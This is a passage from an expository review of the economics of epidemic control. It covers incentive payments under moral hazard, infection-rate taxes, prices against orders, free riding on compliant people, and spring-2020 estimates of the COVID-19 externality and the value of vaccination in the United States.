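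Infections are also hard to detect. Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, cite a study of the cruise ship Diamond Princess, whose passengers all took tests after an outbreak in February 2020. About half of the confirmed cases had no symptoms. By comparing death rates among all infections and among reported cases, Phelan and Toda estimate that health authorities recorded about a fifth of COVID-19 infections. A payment for isolating cannot reach people with undetected infections, because neither they nor the government knows they are infectious.

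### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when a person's effort affects a result but whoever wants to reward the effort can see only the result. Suppose that being careful for a month costs someone 2 and lowers her chance of infection from 30 to 10 percent. An infection would cost her 5, so care saves her only 1 and she chooses not to be careful. Her infection would also cost other people 20, so her care is worth 5 in total.

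If the government could see that a person was careful, it could pay her 1 for it. Since it sees only whether she falls ill, it has to offer a bonus for staying healthy. Care raises her chance of getting the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 5 to make care worthwhile. Nine in ten careful people receive it, so it costs the government an average of 4.5 per person. The government can recover 3.5 through an entry charge, the most that people would pay to take part, so the net cost is again 1.

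However, what a careful person gets from the scheme now depends on luck. They gain 1.5 if they stay healthy and lose 3.5 if they fall ill anyway. If people dislike this risk, the government has to lower the entry charge to compensate them, and this compensation is the cost of not seeing their effort.

The incentive-compatibility constraint sets the minimum bonus, and the participation constraint sets the maximum entry charge. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which is not about epidemics, describes the usual procedure of finding the best contract that makes people choose high effort, then checking whether the effort is worth what the contract costs.

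With a whole population, the government is the leader in a Stackelberg game. It announces a payment rule, people respond, and their responses form a Nash equilibrium, which the government predicts when choosing the rule. The full-information schedule in the previous section had the same structure, but its payments depended directly on activity.

### Payments that depend on a person's health history

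In *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics*, Aurell, Carmona and colleagues (2020) design a policy for a regulator who can observe each person's health but not their level of contact with others. The regulator recommends a contact level for each group (susceptible, infectious and recovered) and makes a final payment to each person that depends on when, if ever, they were ill. People can reject the scheme if its expected cost to them is too high.

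Ignoring a recommendation also makes a person worse off, by an amount that grows with the square of the deviation. Aurell and colleagues describe this as a penalty, but a government could not collect it as a fine without seeing people's contacts, so it makes more sense as social pressure or a feeling of duty.

A susceptible person chooses

contact level = recommended level − (β × λ × i / c) × D

where β is the transmission rate, λ is the recommended level for infectious people, i is the infectious share, c measures how much deviations matter to her, and D is how much worse off she would be if she became infected, including any effect on her payment. Infectious people follow their recommendation exactly, because they have no infection left to avoid.

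The formula shows how large the payments have to be. In one numerical example, β is 0.25, λ is about 0.7 and c is 10. To make people go out 0.05 less than the recommended level when 10 percent are infectious, D has to be 29. When 1 percent are infectious, it has to be 286, because a person's contacts then barely affect whether she falls ill. An illness itself costs about 5, so most of D would have to come from the payment, and the scheme amounts to a heavy charge on falling ill. The public may not accept this, as Rowthorn and Toxvaerd warned about taxing infected people. The charge would also give people a strong reason to hide an infection, although the model assumes that they cannot.

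The policy is difficult to calculate because every candidate policy leads to a different equilibrium, and solving for each one would take too long. Aurell and colleagues track the future cost each person expects under the policy, updating it as her health changes, so that a computer can simulate a population forward in time. Neural networks represent the policy, and the computer repeatedly adjusts them to lower the regulator's cost. In a simple case with a nearly exact solution, the method came very close to the lowest possible cost.

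In that case people do not mind risk, so the regulator does as well as it would if it could see their contacts. The final payment can make susceptible people choose any contact level the regulator could have ordered, as the bonus and entry charge did above. The regulator also takes people's own losses into account, because it has to compensate them enough that they take part.

Aurell and colleagues also tested fixed policies over 50 days, with an R0 of 2.5 and 10 percent of people infectious at the start. Recommended contacts fell by 0.3 for either the first ten days or the last ten. The early lockdown led to fewer infections, and they conclude that early action is more effective. But the comparison favors the early lockdown, because without one infections peak around day 15 and most have already happened by day 40, when the late lockdown starts. The early lockdown also moved the peak to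 about day 28, so some of the infections it seemed to prevent may only have been delayed until after day 50.

In a larger model that includes deaths, susceptible people were more cautious than the regulator recommended. A regulator who assumes that everyone will obey can therefore overestimate or underestimate how cautious people will be.

### A tax that depends on the infection rate

Hubert and colleagues assume that the government sees only the shares of the population who are susceptible and infectious. The tax at the end of the lockdown depends on how those shares changed. If infections followed the SIR equations exactly, the government could work out people's contacts from the growth in cases. The model therefore adds random shocks to transmission, so a rise in infections may be due to carelessness or bad luck.

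The tax depends on a rate, Z, that the government varies over time. With a Z of 30, a rise of one percentage point in the infectious share lowers the population's utility by 0.3, and a fall raises it by the same amount. Without testing, the population responds by choosing

transmission rate = 0.2 − s × i × Z

where 0.2 is the normal rate. Suppose nearly everyone is susceptible and 0.3 percent are infectious. A Z of 30 then lowers the transmission rate to 0.11, which is just enough to stop infections from growing.

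Because Z determines the response, the government only has to find the best Z for every combination of the two shares and the utility it has promised people. Hubert and colleagues calculate this backwards from the last day. They use an R0 of 2, an illness of about ten days and a lockdown of 200 days.

Without any policy, up to 17.5 percent of people are infectious at the peak, and 60 to 80 percent catch the disease. With the tax, infections stay low for most of the lockdown. They may start to rise again near the end, when Z falls to zero and few people are immune, so the tax mainly provides time to develop a vaccine or expand testing.

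For about the first 20 days, Z is negative, so the population's payment rises with infections and people make no effort. Hubert and colleagues compare this with the cheques that the American government sent to citizens in 2020, but concede that the result may be a numerical artefact. The comparison is loose because those cheques did not depend on the infection rate.

Testing in this model reduces the random variation that hides people's effort and lets the government isolate infectious people. A programme that cuts the variation to a quarter also halves transmission at any given level of contacts. With an R0 of 2, this would stop infections from growing even if people lived normally. When the government could choose both the tax and the amount of testing, people's contacts were closer to normal than under the tax alone, and there were fewer infections.

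To measure the loss from moral hazard, Hubert and colleagues compared this policy with one where the government directly sets everyone's contacts. The government's loss was 0.287 with the tax, 15 percent higher than the 0.249 under direct control. Under direct control, the best tax is constant, because the government no longer needs it to change behavior and people prefer a certain payment to a risky one. Hubert and colleagues describe the costs and preferences behind these figures as relatively arbitrary, so the 15 percent is an illustration of the method, not an estimate for any real policy.

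The model also treats the whole population as one decision maker. In a large city, one person's caution would barely change a city-wide tax, so she would have almost no reason to stay in. The tax aligns the population's interests with the government's but does not prevent free riding within the population. Because the population acts as one in the model, free riding also cannot explain the high peak in the case without a policy. That peak occurs because the population is assumed to fear infection very little when few people are ill, while the government's costs are not so small.

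It is also doubtful that the policy makes people better off. The government only has to leave them as well off as they would be in an epidemic where nobody takes precautions, and the best policy leaves them at exactly that level. They would be at least as well off, by their own valuation, if the government did nothing. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum may be too harsh and expect a different one to change mainly the fixed part of the tax.

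Neither design limits what the government can spend. *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (2026) adds such a limit to the same kind of game.

### Why testing can make things worse

Phelan and Toda study a government that can restrict activity but may lose the power to enforce its rules. People know their health state only if they receive a diagnosis. Everyone else has to guess whether they are susceptible, infectious or recovered.

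Phelan and Toda, like Garibaldi and colleagues, separate static from dynamic externalities. A government that can enforce a lockdown only briefly cannot affect the future course of the epidemic much, so only the static externality matters to it. Phelan and Toda prove that such a government never wants undiagnosed people to be more active than they choose to be, or less than half as active. The difference between the activity people choose and the activity the government wants is at most proportional to the number of undiagnosed infections, so it disappears as testing becomes perfect. If every infectious person has a diagnosis, an undiagnosed person who goes out cannot infect anybody and risks only her own health.

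This does not mean that perfect testing removes the need for intervention. The infectious people who know their state still harm others, and the remedy for that is quarantine. In the worked example from the first section, the loss from infection was 0.5 × a × ā. Suppose that tests now identify some of the infectious people, who either live normally or stay at home:

| Infectious people diagnosed | What they do | Activity of others, equilibrium | Activity of others, optimum | Cost per person in equilibrium |
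|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.278 |
| Half | Live normally | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.320 |
| All | Live normally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Half | Stay at home | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.180 |
| All | Stay at home | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The costs are those borne by undiagnosed people, who make up nearly the whole population. When diagnosed people live normally, better testing closes the gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum, but it makes undiagnosed people worse off because they have to be more careful to avoid infection.

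Phelan and Toda found the same pattern in a model of COVID-19 with an R0 of 2.5. If diagnosed people lived normally, both deaths and the total loss rose with the share of infections diagnosed. If they cut their activity to 0.4 as soon as they were diagnosed, the gains were large even when testing missed many infections. In Hubert and colleagues' model, testing always comes with isolation, which is one reason it looks so useful there.

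Lockdowns of undiagnosed people achieved much less, and even the best one reduced the loss from the epidemic by less than 10 percent compared with the equilibrium. The best plan also depended on how long the government could enforce it and when it expected a vaccine. With a vaccine about a year away, a government that could enforce its plan long-term would restrict activity earlier than people do themselves, and for longer. With no vaccine in prospect, it would encourage activity until herd immunity and restrict it afterwards, much as in Schnyder and colleagues' schedule. A government that could enforce its plan only in the short term would never encourage activity, even with no vaccine in prospect.

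### Prices against orders

Governments mostly responded to COVID-19 with orders rather than taxes, but an order enforced by fines can act like a tax. If the fine for an illegal outing is 100 and the police catch one offender in 20, the order works like a tax of 5 per outing for people who care only about the money.

A price works better than an order when people differ in ways that the government cannot see. Suppose two people each go out twice a week, and an outing is worth 9 to one and 1 to the other. If an order halves everyone's outings, they lose 10 in total. With a tax of 5 per outing, the first person keeps both outings, and the second gives up both and loses only 2. The total number of outings is the same, and the government did not need to know who valued them more.

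As in Plank and colleagues' model, a uniform order that also keeps recovered people at home can be worse than doing nothing. According to Phelan and Toda's summary, Fenichel (2013) gives another reason, which is that recovered people who go out benefit others by making it less likely that a susceptible person meets someone infectious.

Uncertainty about how people will respond can favour either a tax or an order. In the first section's example, a tax of 0.25 brought activity to the optimum of 0.5. If staying in turns out to be harder than the government expected, by 0.1 for each unit of activity given up, the optimum rises to 0.55. People who pay the tax choose 0.567, while an order keeps them at 0.5, so the tax comes closer to the new optimum. The tax lets people act on what they know about their own lives, and the risk of infection keeps them from raising their activity far above the optimum.

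An order is safer than a tax when a small excess of activity does great harm, for example because hospitals are nearly full. The optimal level of activity then stays close to 0.5 however hard people find it to stay in. Suppose each case infects 0.9 others when activity is 0.5. If contacts rise with the square of activity, each case infects 1.16 others at 0.567, and after ten rounds of infection there are about 12 times as many new cases as at 0.5. A government could avoid most of these extra cases if it could revise the tax every week, but reliable case numbers often arrive late.

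The general rule, which the economist Martin Weitzman derived in 1974, is that a limit on quantity is better than a price if the marginal harm rises more steeply than the marginal cost of cutting back. A price is therefore especially risky when all outings are worth about the same to people, because a tax just below that value has no effect and one just above it stops nearly all of them. *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (2026) notes that when the cost of control is linear in this way, a planner's best policy also tends to jump between extremes.

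People who cannot stay at home also fare differently under a tax than under an order. Suppose the person who values her outings at 9 is a care worker and the outings are her shifts. She pays 10 in tax and gets back 5 when the government shares out the revenue equally, so she loses 5 a week. The other person, who can work at home, gives up outings worth 2 and receives 5. An order without exemptions would be worse for the care worker, because she would lose a shift worth 9. An order that exempts her work would cost her no money, but she would still be exposed to infection.

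The government could keep most of the advantages of a tax by giving people who must go out for work a number of tax-free outings, but it would have to know who those people are. Willingness to pay is also a poor guide to need when incomes differ. A tax of 5 may stop a poor person from visiting her mother while a rich person continues to eat out. Sick pay and isolation grants, which a later section examines, address the same problem by compensating people for lost income.

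### Free riding on people who comply

Some people follow official advice voluntarily, without any tax or order. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study how others respond to these people in *Incorporating Authority Perception, Economic Status, and Behavioral Response in Infectious Disease Control*. They use a survey conducted in Illinois from November 2024 to March 2025 to divide a population into six groups by income and by whether people want to follow guidelines. About 52 percent of the model's population is indifferent to the guidelines.

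Everyone in the model chooses how much to socialise and how much effort to put into getting vaccinated. Followers lose utility when they depart from the recommended level of contact, and indifferent people lose utility when they socialise less than normal. Both groups also want to avoid infection. Normal contact is 1, and the basic guideline recommends 0.9.

| Change from the basic case | Fall in peak infections, percentage points | Largest gap in infections between groups, percentage points |
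|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.9 |
| Guideline of 0.6 for infected people only | 4.1 to 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Guideline of 0.6 for everyone | 6.9 to 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Cheaper vaccination | 0.4 to 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Everyone is a follower | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.2 |

Under the strict guideline for everyone, indifferent people socialised more than before, because the followers' caution made it safer to go out. When indifferent people were most careful, the increase was 0.025 to 0.034, about a tenth of the 0.3 cut in the guideline. In the vaccination game, by contrast, free riding could cancel the whole effect of vaccinating part of the population by law. Under the guideline, followers also put less effort into vaccination than indifferent people with the same income, because strict distancing already protected them.

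The guideline for infected people accounted for about half of the reduction in peak infections and narrowed the gap between groups more than the other two policies did. Susceptible people could also socialise slightly more than in the basic case. This agrees with Phelan and Toda's finding that quarantine achieves more than a general lockdown, although the guideline again requires people to know that they are infected.

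Liu and colleagues conclude that cheaper vaccination does little unless governments combine it with distancing guidelines. The comparison favours guidelines because people in the model who follow them lose nothing by staying in, even when the guideline is lowered from 0.9 to 0.6. Real people would miss work and company.

Poorer people are also the most careful in the model when infections peak, probably because they lose more from an illness. In reality, many of them cannot work from home, so the model may underestimate how many would become infected.

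## Estimates of the gap for COVID-19 in the United States

In the spring of 2020, three teams of economists estimated the gap between self-interested behaviour and the social optimum for COVID-19 in the United States. They had to guess how deadly the virus was, how many people each case would infect and when a vaccine would arrive, so their estimates differ widely. Later revisions and data have changed some of them.

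### What one infection costs

In *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*, Bethune and Korinek (2020) estimated what one more infection costs the person who catches it and what it costs society. In their model, R0 is 2.5, an infection lasts three weeks, a quarter of the economy depends on physical contact, and people know whether they are susceptible, infectious or recovered.

The estimate starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,030 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10.3 million to prevent one death. Bethune and Korinek use this figure for a 40-year-old and lower ones for older people, who have fewer years to lose. An average infection causes an expected loss of about $50,000, and crowded hospitals add 40 percent to this when 1 percent of the population is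 infected. At that level of infection, people act as if catching the disease would cost them about $80,000, while each infection costs society about $286,000.

The gap is large because infectious people who care only about themselves have no reason to avoid infection, so they live normally. A susceptible person cuts her activity by 35 percent when 1 percent of people are infected, and by 75 percent when 5 percent are. An infectious person who lives normally infects about 0.83 people a week if everyone else is susceptible and also lives normally.

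The planner instead isolates infectious people almost completely and lets everyone else live nearly as usual. Infections become negligible after about eight weeks. Output falls by only 0.5 percent at first and is almost back to normal within six weeks. In equilibrium, output falls by 8 percent at first, keeps falling as the disease spreads, and is still 5 percent below normal after nearly two years, by which time almost half the population has been infected.

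The $286,000 cost of an extra case includes the burden of isolating the infected person and the harm to those she infects, and it assumes the country already follows the best policy. An infectious person who lives normally for a week causes about 0.83 infections at $286,000 each, so the corrective tax on that week would be about $236,000. Hardly anyone could pay that, so in practice the tax would work like a quarantine order.

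If the government cannot tell who is infectious, it has to restrict everyone, and each extra case adds to the restrictions on the whole population. The social cost of an infection is then $576,000. The abstract's figure of $586,000 is probably a mistake, because the paper's text, Korinek and Bethune's first version and their column *COVID-19 infection externalities* all give the lower figure. Under this policy, activity that involves contact initially falls to about a quarter of its normal level and output falls by 17 percent. The column describes such containment as optimal "but only just". In the version that Korinek and Bethune (2020) published in *Covid Economics*, containment is no longer optimal if only economic losses count.

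A University of Virginia news article from about late June 2020 gives much lower estimates, with a private cost of $18,000 per infection and a social cost of about $55,000. Both are roughly a fifth of the April figures, but the ratio of social to private cost fell only from 3.6 to 3.1. ASCINA (2020), a network of Austrian scientists in North America, published the abstract of a talk that Korinek gave in December. The abstract gives a private cost of about a quarter of the social cost, and an estimated cost to other people of $46,000 to $80,000 for each week that an infected person does not isolate. The lower figure is close to the cost of 0.83 infections at $55,000 each.

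The ratio of social to private cost also depends on the assumed loss from an infection. When Bethune and Korinek counted only the economic cost of the disease, that loss fell by 88 percent. Susceptible people in their model then took fewer precautions, and the ratio rose to almost six.

### What one vaccination is worth

Bethune and Korinek also calculated that when 1 percent of people are infected and nobody is immune, vaccinating one person is worth $26,000 to her and $430,000 to society. She benefits because she can no longer catch the disease and no longer has to avoid it. Her benefit is less than the $80,000 cost of an infection because she might have escaped infection anyway.

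A vaccination is worth more to society than the $286,000 cost of an infection because the two figures describe different populations. In the vaccination estimate, infectious people live normally, so preventing one case can prevent a long chain of others. If the planner isolates infectious people, the chains are short and another vaccination is worth only $40 to society. If the planner cannot identify them and restricts everyone, another vaccination is worth about $24,000.

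These values are for one extra vaccination. Multiplying $430,000 by the American population gives about $142 trillion, or seven years of the country's output, which is far more than the epidemic could cost in this model. Another vaccination is worth less as immunity spreads. When 60 percent of people are immune, it is worth $1,800 to the person who gets it and $67,000 to society, so a corrective subsidy would have to fall as well.

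### Acting at once in the hope of a cure

Jarosch and colleagues assume that people do not know they are infected until they recover or die. An infectious person therefore stays as cautious as a susceptible one, for her own sake, and the government has to treat the two alike. They set R0 at 3.1 and the share of infected people who die at 0.62 percent, and they count each death as a loss of $3.9 million. In the model, a perfect cure arrives at a random time, after 18 months on average.

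| Expected cost per person | Illness and death | Distancing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | $21,223 | $0 | $21,223 |
| Nash equilibrium | $11,374 | $1,277 | $12,652 |
| Social optimum | $860 | $7,227 | $8,087 |
| Suppression until a cure arrives | $78 | $8,334 | $8,412 |

Voluntary caution achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in losses. The price of anarchy is 1.56, well above the values in the distancing games without a vaccine. Illness and death account for about 90 percent of the loss in equilibrium, while distancing accounts for about 90 percent at the optimum.

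In equilibrium, people barely reduce their activity until about 0.1 percent of the population is infected, and then cut it by up to 40 percent. The planner cuts activity by 39 percent on the first day. One reason is that the first few outings people give up are worth very little to them, while even a short delay in the epidemic is valuable because a cure may arrive before most people are exposed. Since the risk of infection depends on the square of activity, cutting activity to 61 percent of normal lowers the number of people each case infects from 3.1 to about 1.15. Infections then grow so slowly that they peak after almost a year, at 0.07 percent of the population, compared with 2.6 percent after 50 days in equilibrium.

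The restrictions have to last because the policy keeps people from becoming immune. If activity returned to normal after a year, nearly everyone would still be susceptible and infections would rise rapidly. The planner therefore restricts activity for decades if no cure is found, though in the model the chance of finding one within two years is 74 percent.

Jarosch and colleagues also calculated how many Americans would have died by 1 July 2020:

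| | Deaths by 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| No response | 1,925,000 |
| Nash equilibrium | 564,000 |
| Observed | 129,000 |
| Social optimum, starting on 13 March | 5,500 |

The early date favours the optimum because the optimum postpones many deaths. If a cure never came, about as many people would eventually die at the optimum as in equilibrium, after years of restrictions. With later deaths given less weight and the possible timing of a cure taken into account, the health losses are equivalent to 953,000 immediate deaths in equilibrium and 72,000 at the optimum. The extra distancing costs $5,950 per person, or about $2.2 million for each death avoided. This is worthwhile if avoiding a death is valued at $3.9 million, but a government that valued it at less than $2.2 million would prefer the equilibrium to this plan.

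The size of the gap depends heavily on the expected cure and on several other assumptions:

| Change to the model | Cost in equilibrium | Cost at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,652 | $8,087 | 1.56 |
| Cure takes three years on average | $14,834 | $12,618 | 1.18 |
| Infection half as costly | $7,373 | $6,300 | 1.17 |
| Longer infectious period, R0 of 6.4 | $17,772 | $15,406 | 1.15 |
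| 1 percent infected at the start | $13,072 | $9,016 | 1.45 |
| Distancing loss of (1 − a)²/2 | $11,384 | $5,830 | 1.95 |

Doubling the wait for a cure cuts the gain from coordination from $4,565 to $2,216 per person. Holding infections down for so long costs too much, so the planner lets a substantial wave of infection through. The same happens if an infection is half as costly, or if R0 is so high that people would have to give up much more of their activity to slow the disease. People's own behaviour hardly changes when the cure is slower, because they worry mainly about being infected in the near future.

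### Containment as a tax on consumption

*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) models how an epidemic affects spending and work. At the start, a sixth of infections come from shopping and other consumption, a sixth from work, and the rest from contacts unrelated to either. People know their health state, so infectious people again have no selfish reason to avoid shops and workplaces.

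The government in this model taxes all consumption and returns the revenue in equal payments. The tax stands for measures such as closing restaurants or ordering people to stay at home. At a rate of 43 percent, a $100 purchase costs $143. People buy less, and they also work less because their wages buy less. The payments return the money but do not restore the incentive to spend, as in the first section's example. If everyone were healthy, a tax at rate μ would lower consumption to 1/√(1 + μ) of its normal level, a fall of 16 percent when μ is 43 percent. Eichenbaum and colleagues found very similar results in a version where the government directly sets everyone's consumption and hours of work.

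In the main version of the model, a vaccine and a treatment each take a year on average to arrive, and the fatality rate is 0.5 percent but rises when many people are ill at once. The best tax starts at 43 percent, rises to 76 percent in week 32, and then falls as more people become immune.

| If no vaccine or treatment arrives | Equilibrium | Best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the peak | 4.7% | 2.5% |
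| Deaths, share of population | 0.40% | 0.26% |
| Fall in consumption, first-year average | 7% | 22% |

The policy saves about half a million American lives but makes the recession three times as deep. The estimate was roughly 600,000 lives in the abstract of the March 2020 version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted at the time.

Versions of the model with fewer features show where the result comes from:

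| Included in the model | Deaths in equilibrium | Deaths with the best tax | American lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic epidemic only | 0.27% | 0.21% | 200,000 |
| Possible treatment | 0.27% | 0.21% | 200,000 |
| Possible vaccine | 0.27% | 0.24% | 100,000 |
| Crowded hospitals | 0.40% | 0.22% | 600,000 |
| All three | 0.40% | 0.26% | 500,000 |

In the basic version, the tax starts at 4.5 percent and peaks at 72 percent in week 37. It starts low because one person's shopping does little harm when hardly anyone is infected, and because the population has to reach herd immunity anyway. A possible vaccine makes it optimal to impose strict measures at once. The vaccine version saves the fewest lives in the table because its figures are for the case in which the vaccine never comes. A possible treatment has little effect on the best policy because it would also cure people already infected,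 which makes delaying infections less urgent. Jarosch and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made no important difference whether people were waiting for a vaccine or a cure.

If the government abandons the policy after 12 weeks, consumption jumps by about 17 percent, but infections soon rise and cause a second recession, and more people die than if the policy had continued. A government that knew who was infectious could avoid most of this trade-off between consumption and deaths. It would keep infectious people away from work and bring them what they needed, and there would be almost no recession. This is very close to Bethune and Korinek's best policy.

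In an April 2021 revision, Eichenbaum and colleagues compared the model's predictions with actual outcomes. American output was 3.6 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019, while the model had predicted a fall of 4.7 percent without containment. Output fell 10.7 percent from the end of 2019 to the spring of 2020, about twice the model's 5.4 percent. Neither comparison is a strict test, because the country did impose restrictions. The model predicted 500,000 to 1.5 million deaths without successful vaccination. The official count had reached 460,000 by February 2021 and passed one million in 2022, although most adults had been vaccinated by then. The model's clearest failure was the deadly second wave in the winter of 2020–21, which was much larger than any it could produce. They suspect that seasonal changes in transmission and changes in how people reacted to the risk caused that wave.

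### People withdrew before the orders

All three models predict that people will reduce their activity without being told to, and location data from mobile phones support this. The American government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, which had few direct legal effects on daily life. Google data used by Jarosch and colleagues show that over the following week, before stay-at-home orders covered any significant share of the population, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by 34 percentage points, to workplaces by 29 and to transit stations by 27. The next week, orders spread across half the country, and these visits fell by only another 10 to 12 points. Activity began to recover in mid-April, and the trend did not change noticeably when states eased their orders.

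Other comparisons also suggest that lockdowns and closures were not the only cause of the fall in activity. Activity dropped considerably in Stockholm, which had no lockdown, though less than in Oslo and Copenhagen, which did. Visits to American businesses also declined in the days before the businesses closed. Jarosch and colleagues cite a study by Goolsbee and Syverson, who attributed only 7 points of a 60-point fall in activity to stay-at-home orders.

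This evidence does not isolate the effect of self-interest. Many schools closed and many states limited gatherings before the stay-at-home orders, but Jarosch and colleagues' comparison includes only those orders. Some people may also have stayed in to protect others, or because their employers sent them home. And a fall in visits does not mean that people had reached the social optimum.

People also cut back their activity much faster than the model predicts. Activity fell by about 30 percent in the first week, while in the model's equilibrium it falls by 1.6 percent in that week and takes three more weeks to fall by roughly 30 percent. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the risk or cared about infecting others. Either could explain much of the difference between the 564,000 deaths in equilibrium and the 129,000 observed. Infections in the model initially grow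 by 30 percent a day, or about sixfold in a week, so reacting a week or two earlier prevents many deaths. The difference of 435,000 therefore does not measure how many lives the government's orders saved.

### Why the estimates differ

| | Bethune and Korinek | Jarosch and colleagues | Eichenbaum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.45 |
| Value of a life | $10.3 million at age 40, less for older people | $3.9 million | $9.3 million |
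| Expected loss from one infection, hospitals not crowded | $50,000 | $24,000 | $47,000 |
| People know they are infected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vaccine or cure | None in the main model | Cure, 18 months on average | Vaccine and treatment, one year each on average |
| Best policy when everyone must be treated alike | Eradicate the disease | Delay infections | Limit and delay infections |

The assumed value of a life matters less than it might seem. Jarosch and colleagues use the lowest value per death, because they count only the 14.5 years of life that an average victim loses, at $270,000 a year. They still find a large gain from restrictions, because in their model distancing costs fairly little and there is a good chance of a cure. Even their loss per infection is well above the New Zealand estimates. But a lower value could reverse the recommendation in either of the first two models. Blanket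 containment is only just optimal in Bethune and Korinek's model, and the plan Jarosch and colleagues recommend costs $2.2 million per death avoided.

Mainly infectious people need to change their behaviour if they know they are infectious, but everyone does if nobody knows their own state. COVID-19 was in between, since many people had symptoms or a positive test and many others had neither. In Phelan and Toda's model of this middle case, even the best lockdown reduced the total loss by less than 10 percent, compared with 36 percent in Jarosch and colleagues' model.

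Bethune and Korinek's optimum also depends on eradication. It leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so one missed or imported case could restart the epidemic. They acknowledge in their column that periodic outbreaks would follow if other countries failed to control the disease. Jarosch and colleagues assume that distancing cannot eradicate it, partly because the virus can survive in animals and return. COVID-19 later became endemic, which supports their assumption. In their model, however, suppressing the disease until a cure arrives costs only 4 percent more than the optimum, so a government could aim for very few infections without expecting to eliminate the virus.

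Eichenbaum and colleagues chose an R0 at the low end of the estimates available in 2020 because higher values made the epidemic in their model implausibly fast and severe. With an R0 of 2.95, for instance, 31 percent of the population would be infected at the peak, in week 13. They suggest that a higher value would require a model in which people can also wear masks, see fewer friends or switch to safer kinds of shopping and work. With such options, the same reduction in infections would cause a smaller recession, so containment may not require a fall in consumption as large as 22 percent.

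None of the models accounts for the owners of shops and workplaces, who have their own reasons to limit infection on their premises. *Externality and COVID-19* argues that the usual estimates of the externality are too high, partly because of this omission.

When a government should act depends mostly on how long it must wait for a vaccine. For Garibaldi and colleagues, the wait also determines whether self-interested people are too careful or not careful enough. In their column, Bethune and Korinek expected a vaccine to take at least 18 to 24 months. The first Americans outside clinical trials were vaccinated in December 2020, nine months after the national emergency began, which strengthens the case for the early restrictions that Jarosch and colleagues recommended. However, their model assumes that a cure ends all danger on the day it is discovered. Most American adults couldn't get a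 vaccine until the spring of 2021, and vaccinated people could still catch the disease and pass it on.

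## When self-interested people are too cautious

The tax and subsidy schedule for distancing at first encouraged activity, because early in that epidemic people stayed in more than the planner wanted. Going out puts others at risk, but a person who recovers with lasting immunity can no longer pass the disease on, which protects people who have not yet had it. If this protection is worth more to others than the harm the person does while infectious, the right correction is to subsidize going out.

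### The race to be last

Garibaldi and colleagues call this benefit the immunity externality. Suppose an epidemic can end only after 60 percent of people have caught the disease. If everyone is equally vulnerable, it would be efficient to choose the 60 percent at random, but nobody wants to be chosen. People stay in and hope that others will catch the disease first. Garibaldi and colleagues call this a "rat race to shield". Most people still catch the disease, and their efforts to avoid it prolong the epidemic.

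*On the Management of Population Immunity* (Toxvaerd and Rowthorn, 2020) describes herd immunity as a good that recovered people provide and only susceptible people enjoy. An infected person will never be susceptible again, so she has no selfish reason to care how much immunity she provides. The paper applies this to drugs that speed up recovery. Suppose an illness costs a patient 50 a day, and a drug shortens it from ten days to five. She will pay up to 50 a day for the drug, whether the people around her are all susceptible or all immune. For society, the drug is most valuable at the start, when nearly everyone is still at risk. Treating the first few patients might stop the epidemic, but if the drug costs 51 a day, none of them will buy it.

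Toxvaerd and Rowthorn find that people tend to use too little treatment and vaccination. Their results support the idea that immunity benefits others, but they do not model distancing, so the results do not support the claim that people stay in too much. Vaccination provides immunity without making anyone ill, whereas going out provides it only through infection.

### Early and late infections

How one extra infection affects other people depends on when it happens. Suppose R0 is 2.5, no vaccine is coming, and people adjust their behaviour so that 68 percent of the population eventually catch the disease, whatever happens to any one person. Each infection causes a loss of 1.

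| Infected so far when one more person catches the disease | Her own expected loss | Effect on others | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | gain of 0.36 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.53 | gain of 0.53 | 0 |
| 68%, as the epidemic ends | 1 | loss of 4 | 5 |

In the first row, 90 percent of people are still susceptible and 32 percent will never catch the disease, so she had a 36 percent chance of escaping it. When she is infected, she loses that chance and somebody else gains it, because the total number of infections is fixed. At the end of the epidemic, nobody else was going to catch the disease, but her infection starts a new chain in which each case infects an average of 0.8 others, for a total of five cases including hers.

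The benefit to others depends on the total number of cases being fixed. If nobody changed their behaviour, an extra infection at the start of this epidemic would raise the final number of cases by about 0.15. Of this, 0.11 comes from the infected person's own lost chance of escaping infection and 0.04 from harm to others. In that case, immunity cancels most of the harm to others but does not turn it into a benefit.

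This helps explain Garibaldi and colleagues' puzzling finding that people in their simulations are too careless about a mild disease and too cautious about a severe one. They set R0 at 2.4, so at most 41.7 percent of people can escape infection for good. They left out hospital crowding and the static externality to isolate the effects of contagion and immunity.

When an infection reduces lifetime utility by about a sixth of one percent, people distance too little to keep total infections down. After about 18 months, when the epidemic is practically over, 28 percent of people have escaped infection, compared with 36 percent under the planner. When the loss is five times as large, people are careful enough that 40 percent eventually escape, and the planner can raise this only to 41.66 percent. With so few infections left to prevent, the planner mainly tries to shorten the epidemic, and wants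 people to go out more than they choose to for most of the first two years and less after that.

Garibaldi and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2020 working paper that people are too cautious "for reasonable parameter values". In the published abstract, they limit this result to high infection costs.

In the severe case, an extra infection harms others on balance in the first weeks, benefits them in the middle of the epidemic and harms them again at the end. Iwamoto explains part of this pattern with a simplified model in which the transmission rate is constant. The harm from contagion is greatest early on, when many people are still susceptible, while the benefit of immunity is greatest when the disease is common, because each immune person then blocks more infections.

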